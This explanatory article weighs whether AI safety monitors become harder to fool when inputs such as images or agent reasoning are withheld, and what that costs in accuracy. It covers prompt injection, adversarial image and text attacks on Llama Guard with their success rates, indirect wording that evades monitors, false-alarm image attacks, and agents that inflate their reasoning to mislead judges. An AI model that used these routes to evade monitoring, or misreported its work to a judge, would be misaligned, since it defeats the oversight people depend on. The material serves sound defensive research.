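# Removing input information from AI monitors: resistance to attack against accuracy

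## What an AI monitor sees and how it can be attacked

An AI monitor is a model or classifier that reads another AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks the dangerous ones. Companies use monitors because training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests does not always work. But most monitors are machine-learning models too, so a carefully chosen input can fool them as well as the systems they watch. One defence is to give the monitor less information. A designer can withhold images, the user's prompt or an agent's account of its own actions, and can compress or randomise what remains. These steps may make the monitor harder to fool, but they may also remove information it needs to judge accurately.

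A user of a chat service might upload a photograph of two cleaning products and type "what happens if I combine these?" The service's monitor reads the question, the photograph and the model's answer. The question and the photograph are each harmless on their own, and the monitor needs all three to judge whether the answer is a safety warning or a recipe.

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4, a monitor with 12 billion parameters that judges a user's text and image together and that Meta did not design for judging images alone. Developers can use it to check either the user's message or the model's answer. They must leave out the answer when checking the message, but include the user's input when checking the answer, because Meta regards that input as important context. The monitor returns "safe" or "unsafe", and if the content is unsafe, it also names the categories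 of harm from a default list of fourteen.

### Input channels and who controls them

An input channel is one kind of material that a monitor may read. The channels in the chat service above are the user's text, the image, the answer and any standing instructions the company gives its model. An agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, has several more.

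| Input channel | Who writes it | Who else can shape it |
|---|---|---|
| User's text | The user | Anyone whose text the user pastes in |
| Images and other uploads | The user | Whoever made the file |
| Operator's instructions | The company running the service | Normally nobody |
| Model's answer | The model | The user, through the request |
| Model's reasoning | The model | The user, and the authors of anything the model reads |
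| Tool calls | The model | The user, and the authors of anything the model reads |
| Tool results | The authors of the pages, emails and files that the agent opens | The agent, by choosing what to open |

The last column matters partly because the model's answer can contain an attack, even though the company's own model wrote it. A user who controls the request has a good deal of influence over the answer and can try to get the model to include material aimed at the monitor. The attacker is also not always the user. Tool results may include text that a stranger put on a web page months earlier, and an agent may mislead the monitor by describing its work in its reasoning as better or safer than it was.

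A full-view monitor reads every channel unaltered. A restricted monitor has had some input dropped, compressed or randomised.

### Catch rates, false positives and thresholds

Most monitors give each exchange a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the service treats the exchange as dangerous. The catch rate is the share of dangerous exchanges that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so an operator can get a high catch rate by flagging nearly everything.

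Here are invented counts for two monitors, A and B, each run on 200 dangerous exchanges and 10,000 harmless ones.

| Monitor and threshold | Dangerous flagged | Catch rate | Harmless flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strict threshold | 140 of 200 | 70% | 100 of 10,000 | 1% |
| B | 160 of 200 | 80% | 300 of 10,000 | 3% |
| A, looser threshold | 170 of 200 | 85% | 300 of 10,000 | 3% |

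The third row shows that A is the better monitor when it is allowed as many false alarms as B. The first two rows alone would lead a reader to choose B, so two monitors can be meaningfully compared only at equal false-positive rates.

With real monitors, too, most of the apparent gain from combining them can come from a higher false-positive rate. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set each of seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts, then tested them on 344 harmful requests that a chat model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The best single monitor missed 153 of them. The best pair, which flagged a request whenever either member did, missed 45 fewer (108), but its false-positive rate was 1.8%. At that rate, the single monitor missed only 116, so 37 of the 45 extra catches came from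 allowing more false alarms. When Karne held the false-positive rate at 1% for both pairs and single monitors, no pair using this rule beat the best single monitor.

False positives also determine whether a monitor is usable. In an extreme case from *StepShield*, a 2026 study of detectors for misbehaving agents, one detector caught 86% of dangerous cases but also flagged 78% of harmless ones. A second detector caught 95.4% of dangerous cases and flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. In a test set where 8.1% of cases were dangerous, about 9% of the first detector's alerts were real, compared with about 60% of the second's.

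Dangerous requests presumably make up much less than 8.1% of requests in an ordinary chat service. If one exchange in 10,000 is dangerous, monitor A at its strict threshold catches 70 of the 100 dangerous exchanges in a million and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Much of the research therefore uses false alarm rates of 1% or below.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares several statistical methods for choosing a monitor's threshold and finds that calibrating one fixed threshold is simple and effective. The paper also notes that a monitor "is only as good as its signal". No threshold can correct a score that an attacker has corrupted or one computed without the relevant facts.

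### Two ways to fail

Those two troubles are different, and most of the design choices in this field trade one for the other.

In the first, something the monitor reads misleads it. The classic example is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input chosen to make a model misjudge it. In a photograph, the change can be too faint for a person to see. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that images suit this kind of attack because pixel values vary continuously, so attackers can use standard optimisation methods directly. Text is harder to attack this way because it is made of discrete words.

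An attacker can also mislead a monitor through the agent's stated reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this by rewriting an agent's reasoning while leaving its actions and screenshots unchanged. The share of failed tasks that two AI judges scored as successes rose by 20 to 30 percentage points.

An attacker can also redirect the monitor by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in the material a model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. The attack works because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and enforces no boundary between instructions and data. A database can enforce that boundary, so programmers can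 properly fix SQL injection, but David C thinks prompt injection may never have such a fix. A monitor built on a language model is vulnerable whenever it reads something a stranger wrote.

An attacker can sometimes evade a monitor just by wording a request indirectly. Karne had 647 harmful requests each written at three levels of explicitness, with the same aim. Llama Guard 3, an earlier Meta monitor, flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. The chat model behind it answered 12 of the requests in their blunt form and 340 in their indirect form, so the monitor did worse on the wording that the chat model answered more often.

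Second, the monitor can fail because it lacks information it needs, even if nobody tries to trick it. If the chat service's monitor never receives the photograph of the cleaning products, it has only a question about "these" and an answer about a chemical reaction, and it has to guess what "these" are.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, a single-author preprint, puts a ceiling on what guessing can achieve. Let P₀ be the distribution of records that harmless exchanges leave behind, and P₁ the distribution that dangerous ones leave. The total variation distance between them, TV, runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when no record could have come from both. Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of harmless cases that the monitor lets through. For any monitor that reads a single record, however capable:

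balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV(P₀, P₁)

For the proof, a monitor can be described by the set A of records it approves. Its balanced accuracy is then ½ + ½ × [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]. The largest value the bracket can take is, by definition, the total variation between P₀ and P₁.

Xu's test case was a service that stores several customers' data, with a monitor that must decide whether the address in an answer belongs to the customer who asked or to another customer. When the two addresses are equally plausible, TV is 0 and no monitor can do better than chance. Nine language models scored about 50%. Six of them were then given the correct stored value and a rule for comparing it with the answer, and all six scored 100%. With the value but not the rule, they scored only 68.2%. The models had lacked both the stored value and a procedure for using it, and greater capability would not have given them the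 value.

Dropping a channel can never raise TV, since any difference that remains afterwards was already there. An ideal monitor could ignore anything misleading, so it would never gain from reading less. The case for restricted monitors therefore depends entirely on real monitors being far from ideal, as they seem to be. In another of Xu's tests, the leaked value was obviously of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of an address. Even with no attack, the nine models averaged 60.9%, while a 20-line program reached the highest possible score of 100%.

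Removing an input stops attackers from using it to mislead the monitor, but it also lets them hide dangerous content there. For example, a monitor that never receives images cannot be misled by a perturbed one. However, a user who learns that the monitor doesn't check images can put the dangerous part of a request in the picture and keep the text bland.

Whether restricting a monitor's input is worthwhile depends partly on what share of dangerous cases comes from competent attackers. Suppose, again with invented numbers and equal false-positive rates, that a full-view monitor catches 90% of dangerous cases when nobody is trying to fool it and 40% when a competent attacker is. A restricted monitor catches 75% and 65%. If competent attackers account for a share *a* of the dangerous cases, the full-view monitor catches (90 − 50*a*)% overall and the restricted one catches (75 − 10*a*)%. The two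 are equal at *a* = 0.375, and below that the full-view monitor catches more. The 65% figure has to come from tests with attackers who know about the restriction, because otherwise the calculation overstates how well the restricted monitor performs.

### What the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the internals and can only send inputs and look at the results. Many attackers fall in between, such as one who knows which model a company uses but not how the company trained it further.

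Users of the chat service have close to black-box access to the monitor, because they see only whether an answer arrives. Attackers can still build adversarial inputs from a model's verdicts alone, given enough tries, or prepare them on a different model that they have full access to and then use them against the monitor. A provider that bans users after suspicious attempts takes away many of the tries, but it doesn't stop attackers from preparing inputs on another model.

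An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in use and designs the attack against it. This doesn't require knowledge of the monitor's internals, since an attacker may simply have read in the company's documentation that the monitor ignores images. Adaptive attackers are the main concern for restricted monitors, because knowing what a monitor can't see helps them evade it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of researchers publishing defences that they had tested against weak attackers and that stronger attacks then broke. They call for evaluation against strong adaptive attacks, and they regard some tradeoff between robustness and accuracy as inherent.

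### The exchange between O'Gara and Greenblatt

In December 2023 Aidan O'Gara, an AI safety researcher, argued in a post that adversarial robustness matters for preventing catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. He wrote that models did not reliably refuse such requests and that a decade of work on robustness gave little reason to expect a quick fix. He added that monitors are less useful to the extent that attackers can fool them too.

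Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with most of this but thought providers could manage with models' existing robustness. His plan relied on several monitors with different inputs, human review of the most suspicious requests, and bans to stop users from practising against the system. O'Gara accepted that models of the time could probably do the monitoring this required. He was more worried about later systems, especially those that accept images. He argued that these are much harder to defend than text-only systems, and that as they became standard, attacks might regularly get past monitors more than 95% of the time. He said he was not particularly confident about how hard monitoring would become.

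In an answer he labelled a nitpick, Greenblatt wrote that removing more information from a monitor makes its job harder but also makes the monitor harder to fool. For a danger like biological weapons, he expected the loss of accuracy to be small, because a monitor could usually recognise a dangerous answer from its text without seeing what the user had uploaded. Some of the monitors could therefore ignore images. This argument depends on the harm being visible in the answer, so it would not apply to the two cleaning products, where the answer may read like ordinary safety advice.

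He suggested that other monitors could read compressed images. He believed that attackers with white-box access to the compression method had historically beaten this defence, but he saw no need to assume that a provider's attackers would have it. He was also fairly optimistic about randomising the compression so that nobody could know in advance exactly what the monitor would read, although he knew of no tests of this idea.

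## Deciding which inputs are worth keeping

Before dropping an input channel, a designer needs to estimate how much it adds to clean accuracy (the monitor's accuracy when nobody is trying to fool it) and how easily an attacker can alter it. The designer should drop a channel that adds little and is easy to alter, but keep one that attackers can't reach, even if it adds little. The decision is hard when a channel is both informative and easy to alter, as images often are.

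To get a first estimate of how much a channel helps, the designer can compare the monitor's performance with and without it at the same false-positive rate. The monitor should be retrained for each version, since one trained with images will probably do worse without them than one trained without them from the start. The designer also has to test combinations of channels, because removing them one at a time can mislead. If the answer usually repeats what the image shows, removing either one reduces accuracy only a little, but removing both reduces it a lot. With four channels, there are only 15 combinations to try.

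For the second estimate, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* provides a formal measure from research on spam filters. It starts from the message an attacker would ideally send and assigns a cost aᵢ to changing feature i by one unit. (A feature is any measured property of an input, such as whether an email contains the word "cash".) The total cost of a disguise is the sum of aᵢ × |change in feature i| over all features. The measure starts from the ideal message because a disguised message must still serve the attacker's purpose. A blank email would get past any filter, but it wouldn't sell the spammer's product.

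Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, carried out this kind of audit on 13 categories of features used by an earlier malware detector. They asked whether an attacker could easily change each one without breaking the program. The features were all yes-or-no, and they dropped those that an attacker could switch both on and off, which left 8 of the 13 categories. They dropped the internet addresses that a program contacts because an attacker can route traffic through a proxy. They kept file operations because ransomware has to read and write most of the files on a disk, so an attacker can add pointless operations but can't easily remove the real ones.

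A similar audit of the chat service might look like this, with invented figures for a full-view monitor that catches 95% of ordinary misuse.

| Channel | Catch rate lost without it | How cheaply an attacker can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| User's text | 10 points | Cheaply, as long as the chat model still understands the request |
| Image | 15 points | Very cheaply, since many pixel changes leave the picture's meaning intact |
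| Operator's instructions | 2 points | Hardly at all |
| Model's answer | 30 points | Less cheaply, since the answer must still contain the help the attacker wants |

The operator's instructions are worth keeping even for a gain of 2 points in accuracy, because removing them would prevent almost no attacks. Whether to keep the image is harder to decide.

### Why an ideal judge would keep everything

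Suppose a harmless-looking photograph accompanies 90% of harmless exchanges and 30% of dangerous ones. An ideal judge would be less suspicious when it saw the photograph, which is three times as likely in a harmless exchange. If attackers noticed this and attached such photographs to 90% of their requests too, a judge who knew about the change would ignore the photograph and do exactly as well as a judge who had never received it. If attackers attached one every time, the photograph would become slight evidence of danger. So removing an input never helps an ideal judge who knows the attackers' strategy.

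The economics paper *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies what happens when people change their behaviour in response to how they are judged. In one example, a search engine estimates a website's quality from data that the owner can manipulate. If owners' behaviour stayed fixed, the search engine would do best to use the data fully. But as it puts more weight on the data, owners work harder to manipulate them, and the data become less informative.

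In their model a site's observed score is x = η + mβγ. Here η is the site's true quality, γ is the owner's skill at gaming the system, m is how easy manipulation is in general, and β is the weight that the search engine puts on the score. The search engine ranks the site at βx plus a constant and wants this to be as close as possible to η. If quality and gaming skill are uncorrelated and the search engine picks the best constant, its expected squared error is:

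loss = (1 − β)² × Var(η) + m²β⁴ × Var(γ)

The first term is the cost of underusing the data and the second is the cost of manipulation. With m and both variances set to 1, the formula gives these losses:

| Weight β | How the designer arrives at it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fits the rule to data from before anyone manipulated them | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Refits the rule until the weight stops changing | 0.32 |
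| 0.59 | Commits to a weight in advance, allowing for how people will react | 0.29 |
| 0 | Ignores the data | 1.00 |

Ignoring the data does as well as the naive rule here, and better as soon as manipulation gets any easier (m above 1), but it never beats the other two. The best weight falls towards zero as manipulation gets easier but doesn't reach it, so in this model removing the data entirely only makes sense for a designer who would otherwise use them naively. Refitting also falls slightly short. At a weight of 0.59, refitting to the new data would raise the weight to 0.74, but the designer has to keep the lower weight because owners would respond to the higher one with more manipulation.

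Frankel and Kartik call their model deliberately stylised, and a monitor with several channels is much more complicated. Still, a monitor fitted to ordinary conversations and never tested against attackers looks a lot like the first row.

Language models also differ widely in how well they discount a misleading input. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) tested whether models abandon correct answers after someone suggests a wrong one. SmolLM3-3B, a small model, answered 68.5% of questions correctly at first, then abandoned every correct answer when given an explicit wrong suggestion. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 95.3% correctly and resisted wrong suggestions 95.3% of the time. The models were answering questions, not monitoring, but the gap suggests that whether to drop an input channel depends heavily on which model does the monitoring, and that its accuracy without an attack is not enough to decide.

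### Keeping the channel and training the monitor to discount it

If real monitors give a manipulable channel too much weight, the obvious alternative to dropping it is to teach them better weights. Adversarial training tries to do this. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write its goal as:

minimise over θ: the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), where the maximum runs over every δ in Δ

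Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's internal settings, L a measure of error, and Δ the set of changes an attacker could make. For each training example, the developer searches Δ for the change δ that increases L most, then adjusts θ to reduce L on the altered example, and repeats the process. A monitor trained this way should learn to rely less on whatever attackers can easily change.

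The advantage is that the monitor keeps the information, so it can still use the photograph of the cleaning products to work out what "these" are. The developer can also treat features differently. *Adversarial Robustness with Nonuniform Perturbations* allows larger changes to some features than to others, and reports better resistance to realistic attacks in malware detection, credit scoring and spam filtering. A monitor's developer could similarly train against large changes to the image and small changes to the text.

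Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to compute new attacks at every step, and it may need more data. Tsipras and colleagues found that it can improve accuracy on clean inputs when training examples are scarce but reduces that accuracy when they are plentiful. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) also reports that, in earlier work, retraining a malware classifier on adversarial examples drastically increased its false-positive rate. An operator who can tolerate only a 1% false-positive rate would then have to raise the threshold, and might lose much of the training's benefit.

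The bigger worry with adversarial training is that the developer has to guess in advance how attackers will change the input. Tsipras and colleagues note that later attacks defeated many of the proposed training methods. Removing an input channel requires no such guess, because it also blocks misleading inputs in that channel that nobody has thought of yet. A reviewer can also check the removal easily, by confirming what the monitor receives.

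A developer can also train a monitor not to rely too heavily on any one input. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, built a classifier to keep working when features are lost, such as spam words that go out of use or camera pixels that fail. Training assumes that each example will lose the K features that most support its correct label, and finds the weights that perform best under these deletions. The classifier still uses all its features, but spreads its reliance across them.

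They compared it with a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier. In an artificial task with one very informative feature, the support vector machine's error rose as they deleted that feature more often, while their classifier's error stayed roughly constant. Their classifier also lost less accuracy on handwritten digits when they removed up to 150 of the 784 pixels. On a public spam dataset, it did better even with nothing deleted, perhaps because the support vector machine had overfitted its 50 training examples.

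These tests were fairly gentle. In the digit experiments, pixels were deleted at random rather than chosen by an attacker, and Globerson and Roweis tuned K on data with the same number of deletions as the test. A deleted feature is also set to zero, whereas a manipulated image may supply false evidence.

### When dropping the image pays

Suppose a full-view monitor catches 95% of ordinary misuse and 40% of misuse that exploits the image, for instance with an adversarial perturbation, while a restricted monitor that never receives images catches 80% of both at the same false-positive rate. Dropping the image loses 15 percentage points on ordinary misuse and gains 40 on image exploits, so the restricted monitor catches more misuse overall when image exploits make up more than 0.15/0.55, or about 27%, of misuse cases.

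This counts every case as equally harmful. Attackers who make the effort to build an exploit may have worse aims. If their cases do ten times as much harm on average, restriction reduces total harm once 10 × 40*e* exceeds 15 × (1 − *e*), which happens when *e* is above about 3.6%. A provider worried mainly about biological weapons could reasonably drop the image even if very few users know how to exploit it.

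The example has so far left out attackers who respond to the restriction by hiding the dangerous part of a request in an image. The restricted monitor will catch some share *r* of these cases, perhaps because the answer reveals the content. Attackers who choose their best route will use the image to attack the full-view monitor, which catches 40% of them. They will hide their meaning in the image when facing the restricted monitor if *r* is below 80%. Restriction therefore helps against these attackers only if *r* exceeds 40%.

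Most services presumably face a mixture. If a share *e* of attackers choose their best route and the rest behave like ordinary misusers, the restricted monitor performs better overall when 15 × (1 − *e*) is less than (*r* − 40) × *e*, with *r* in percent, which means *e* must exceed 15/(*r* − 25).

| Share of hidden cases the restricted monitor catches (*r*) | Share of attackers choosing their best route above which restriction pays |
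|---|---|
| 80% | 27% |
| 70% | 33% |
| 60% | 43% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 40% or less | Never |

The whole decision can turn on *r*, which only tests with attackers who know about the restriction can supply.

### How attackers use what the monitor ignores

How high *r* can be depends largely on how easily attackers can express the same thing in a form the monitor doesn't check. Li and Vorobeychik studied this in spam filters in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*. A spammer can replace "money" with "cash", or misspell a word, and the message still works. Li and Vorobeychik call this feature cross-substitution.

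Researchers ranked words by how differently they occur in spam and ordinary email, and trained four kinds of classifier on between 5 and 1,000 of the top words. Then they simulated spammers who had a limited number of attempts and could change only so much of each message. Without attackers, each classifier's error typically stopped falling after a certain number of words. With attackers, the best number of words tended to be higher, because a filter that checks fewer words leaves spammers more unchecked words to use instead. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) likewise report that selecting fewer features may make a classifier easier to evade.

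Li and Vorobeychik dropped words because they predicted spam poorly, without considering how easily a spammer could change them. Their result is therefore not evidence against dropping features that are easy to alter, which is what the designer of a restricted monitor intends to do. It does suggest checking whether an attacker can use the dropped channel in place of one that remains. In the chat service this is clearly possible, because a user can either type the name of a chemical or upload a photograph of its label.

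One of their remedies is to group features that can replace each other and record only whether any member of the group is present. This often worked well on a set of Enron emails but relatively poorly on a second spam dataset. Their other remedy is related to adversarial training. They fit a classifier, compute how attackers would respond to it, add those responses to the problem and fit it again. This method had lower error than the alternatives on all three datasets they tried, although the attackers in the tests behaved much like those in training. In the results they describe, the classifier used more features as the attackers became stronger.

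Incer and colleagues grouped features for the same reason. Malware can load a library of functions in two ways, and its author can easily swap one for the other, so the researchers merged the two into a single feature.

### What malware detectors lost by dropping features

Incer and colleagues also measured how their restrictions affected accuracy, using more than a million programs. They compared an ordinary detector that used all 200,000 features with a restricted one that used about 100,000 and was also monotonic, meaning that adding a feature to a program could raise its malware score but never lower it. An attacker therefore gains nothing by padding malware with harmless-looking operations.

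Averaged over five test dates, the ordinary detector caught 74.6% of malware at a 0.9% false-positive rate, and the restricted one caught 61.9% at 1.0%. The gap in detection ranged from about 8 to 20 percentage points across dates. Incer and colleagues call this difference the cost of security, but they didn't measure how much of it came from dropping features and how much from making the detector monotonic.

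In return, no combination of the changes the researchers considered easy can hide malware that the restricted detector would otherwise catch, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector. This is mathematically guaranteed only if they judged correctly which changes are easy. They didn't attack the ordinary detector themselves, but they cite an earlier study in which an attacker who knew the model could evade detection by changing five features on average. If evasion always worked against the ordinary detector, the restricted one would catch more malware overall once 17% of malware authors tried to evade detection (12.7/74.6).

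Incer and colleagues got a better trade-off by running both detectors and flagging a program when either did. With stricter thresholds to keep false positives at about 1%, the pair caught 73% of malware when nobody was evading, against 74% for the ordinary detector alone. The restricted detector accounted for 56 of those 73 points, and attackers can't avoid these detections with easy changes. Under the same assumption about evasion, the pair catches more malware than the ordinary detector once about 2% of malware authors try to evade. Microsoft has since credited Incer and colleagues in an article explaining monotonic models, which attackers can defeat only by removing malicious features.

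A chat monitor could use images in the same one-way manner, letting them raise suspicion but never lower it. Perturbing an image could then at most remove the suspicion that the original would have added. But a photograph of two products that are safe to mix couldn't lower suspicion of an otherwise worrying question, so the operator would have to accept more false alarms or raise the threshold.

### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

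Each of these remedies reduces clean accuracy, and researchers disagree about whether that is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a case in which it is. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. With 900 weak features, each right about 54% of the time, their average is right more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every weak feature by a fifth of its standard deviation can make the average indicate the wrong label.

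Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy then scores at most 19% under attack. In clean data, the strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, and in those cases the weak features nearly always point the other way. A classifier with a 1% error rate can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of them. The attack makes the other 95% of cases look the same, except that the strong feature is right. The classifier therefore follows the strong feature, and is correct, in at most a fifth of that 95%, which is 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability *p* and the classifier's clean error is at most *d*, its accuracy under attack is at most *d* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

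A classifier that ignores the weak features scores 95% with or without the attack. Adversarial training, the rival remedy, leads to the same 95% in this example. Tsipras and colleagues found something similar with real images of handwritten digits. They got a robust classifier by ordinary training on only the features that correlated relatively well with the label. As they added more features, accuracy rose and robustness fell.

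This looks like the opposite of what Li and Vorobeychik found, since both teams dropped the less predictive features. The results probably differ because the attackers do. The attacker in the constructed case can make only small changes, which are enough to overwhelm the weak features but not the strong one, whereas a spammer can replace a highly predictive word as easily as any other. Dropping features helps if those that remain are hard to change, so the audit has to consider how hard each feature is to change as well as how predictive it is.

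Some broader evidence suggests a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and fitted curves to the best combinations of the two. On one curve, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% cuts the size of the change needed to fool a classifier to about a third. However, *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the altered inputs in the constructed case aren't proper adversarial examples by its definition. The objection has some merit, because the shifted weak features look exactly like those of the other class.

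In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness isn't inherent in real images. In four standard datasets, they measured the distance between each image and the nearest image with a different label. Apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, the smallest distance was at least three times the size of the change attackers are usually allowed to make in experiments.

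Yang and colleagues then proved that such a gap makes perfect robustness possible. Suppose images from different classes are always at least 2*r* apart, where *r* is now a distance, and a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. An attacker who moves an image by less than *r* leaves it closer to its own class than to any other, so the label doesn't change. The proof assumes that the classifier knows where every class lies, which no real classifier does. They blame the remaining tradeoff on current training methods, which produce classifiers whose output doesn't change smoothly enough or which generalise poorly from training data to new images. Adding dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the second problem.

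The argument is convincing for small pixel changes to pictures of clearly different things, but it applies less well to monitors, whose categories can be very close together. A safety warning about two cleaning products and a recipe for combining them may share most of their words. Removing a channel can also destroy the gap between categories that the proof needs, because two exchanges that differ only in the photograph become identical without it.

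## Leaving images out

Whether to remove images from a monitor's input depends partly on whether the monitor checks requests or answers, and partly on the harm it is meant to detect.

### Why small changes to an image add up

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, which gives an attacker many values to adjust. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes a Meta monitor of the same name that rescales each image into four squares of 560 by 560 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each image becomes about 3.8 million numbers.

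For small changes, a monitor's score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of these numbers. If wᵢ is the effect of number i on the score, and the attacker can change each number by at most ε, the largest possible shift in the score is about:

shift ≈ ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Each term may be tiny, but there are millions of them, and an attacker with white-box access can make them all act in the same direction. In the example Tsipras and colleagues constructed, small shifts in 900 weak features had the same effect.

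Text doesn't allow such small steps, so attacks on it take more searching, though they can still work.

### How Llama Guard 3 Vision held up

Llama Guard 3 Vision has 11 billion parameters and can classify either a user's request or a model's answer. It receives the request and the image in both cases. On Meta's internal test, without attacks, it caught 62% of harmful requests at a 5.2% false-positive rate and 92% of harmful answers at a 1.6% false-positive rate. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguous requests. If a user sends a photograph of several objects and asks "how do I buy this", the request often doesn't make clear which object the user means, but the answer usually does.

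They then attacked the monitor with full knowledge of its internals, using 100 harmful conversations that included an image. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a change of up to 255 lets the attacker use any picture, while a change of up to 8 is hard to notice.

| Largest change to any colour value | Harmful requests passed as safe | Harmful answers passed as safe |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21% | 6% |
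| 8 | 70% | 22% |
| 128 | 82% | 27% |
| 255 | 82% | 27% |

Even when the attacker could choose any picture, the attack got only 27% of harmful answers past the monitor, so the monitor seems to rely mostly on the answer itself. Chi and colleagues also let the attacker know the harmful answer in advance. A real attacker often wouldn't know it, because the service hides the answers it flags. For this reason, they regard their results as a reasonable upper bound in practice. A better attack could get more harmful answers through, and with 100 conversations the 27% could be off by about nine points.

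Against attackers who can use any image, the full-view monitor still catches 73% of harmful answers but only 18% of harmful requests. A monitor without images would have to beat the corresponding rate against the same attackers to be worth using for either task. Dropping images therefore has much more potential to help with monitoring requests, but requests are also where the monitor most needs the image to know what the user means.

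Chi and colleagues also tested attacks on text, using another 100 harmful conversations without images. The attacker added an optimised string of text to the request or the answer.

| What the monitor judged | Where the attacker added text | Passed as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Nowhere | 4% |
| Request | Request | 72% |
| Answer | Nowhere | 16% |
| Answer | Request | 30% |
| Answer | Answer | 75% |

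The text attack worked about as well against requests as a barely visible change to an image did. So dropping images wouldn't have made this monitor robust to a white-box attacker, who could have switched to text. It would have made the attack slower, and easier to notice because optimised strings tend to look unnatural. Chi and colleagues recommend filters that look for improbable text, though they expect more sophisticated attacks to get around these.

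The 75% in the last row applies only if the attacker can shape the answer. This is much harder, because the attacker has to get past the chat model's own protections and make it repeat the string. But any monitor that reads answers remains vulnerable to this attack, whether or not it also sees images.

One suggestion for safety-critical uses is to limit access to images or add a text-only monitor alongside the one that reads images. Refusing images altogether goes further than withholding them from the monitor, because a user can't hide anything in a picture that the chat model never receives.

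### Newer monitors that read images

*VLMGuard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports figures for a monitor with an image, an attacked image and no image. VLMGuard uses a small classifier to turn the internal signals that a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) produces while processing a request into a score. The latest version of the paper compares the monitor with models as recent as GPT-5.4.

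The performance measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

| What the monitor received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text and image, no attack | 92.0% |
| Text and image, white-box attack on the image (changes up to 16) | 82.4% |
| Text only, no attack | 79.7% |

On this test, leaving out the image did slightly more harm than letting an attacker tamper with every malicious image. If the figures are taken at face value, keeping the image is better no matter how many attackers there are.

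However, the text-only version used a different underlying model, which may account for some of the gap. The attack was also fairly light, with 20 rounds of adjustment per image, and a stronger one might reverse the small gap between the last two rows. AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator could use. On another of the paper's test sets, an AUROC of 94.4% corresponded to a catch rate of 74.5% at a 1% false-positive rate and only 33% at 0.1%.

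The other monitors tested did much worse. HiddenDetect and ASTRA, which also use a model's internal signals, scored 76% and 74% on the same test without an attack. Under the white-box attack they fell to 49% and 56%, which is close to guessing. Dropping the image would probably have helped those two against such attackers. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored only 62% without an attack, compared with 88% for GPT-5.4, so its 2024 results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

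Fang and colleagues also put the whole malicious request in the picture as written text, with a bland message asking the model to read it. VLMGuard scored 95.7% on these cases. A monitor that read only the text of requests would have seen almost no evidence of the attack, and could have done little except flag every message of that kind. Its *r*, the share of hidden cases it catches, could be close to zero.

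### False alarms as an attack

All of these attacks try to get something dangerous past the monitor, but an attacker can also try to make it flag something harmless. Chi and colleagues dismiss this possibility in a footnote, writing that it "does not seem to be a useful goal".

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*. They imagine an attacker, perhaps a competitor of the service, who posts slightly altered pictures of pets and landscapes online. Other people download them and use them in ordinary requests, which the service then blocks. The attacker doesn't know what these people will type, so the picture has to set off the monitor whatever text accompanies it.

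The researchers tested this on four monitors, including Llama Guard 3 Vision, with 100 everyday images from each of two datasets. Before the images were altered, the monitors flagged almost none of the requests. With changes of up to 16 per colour value, they flagged between 76% and 86%, even though the attack had not been tuned to those requests. Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged at least 75% of the altered images even when no text came with them. The attacker could also usually choose which violation the monitor reported, such as violent crime or sexual content.

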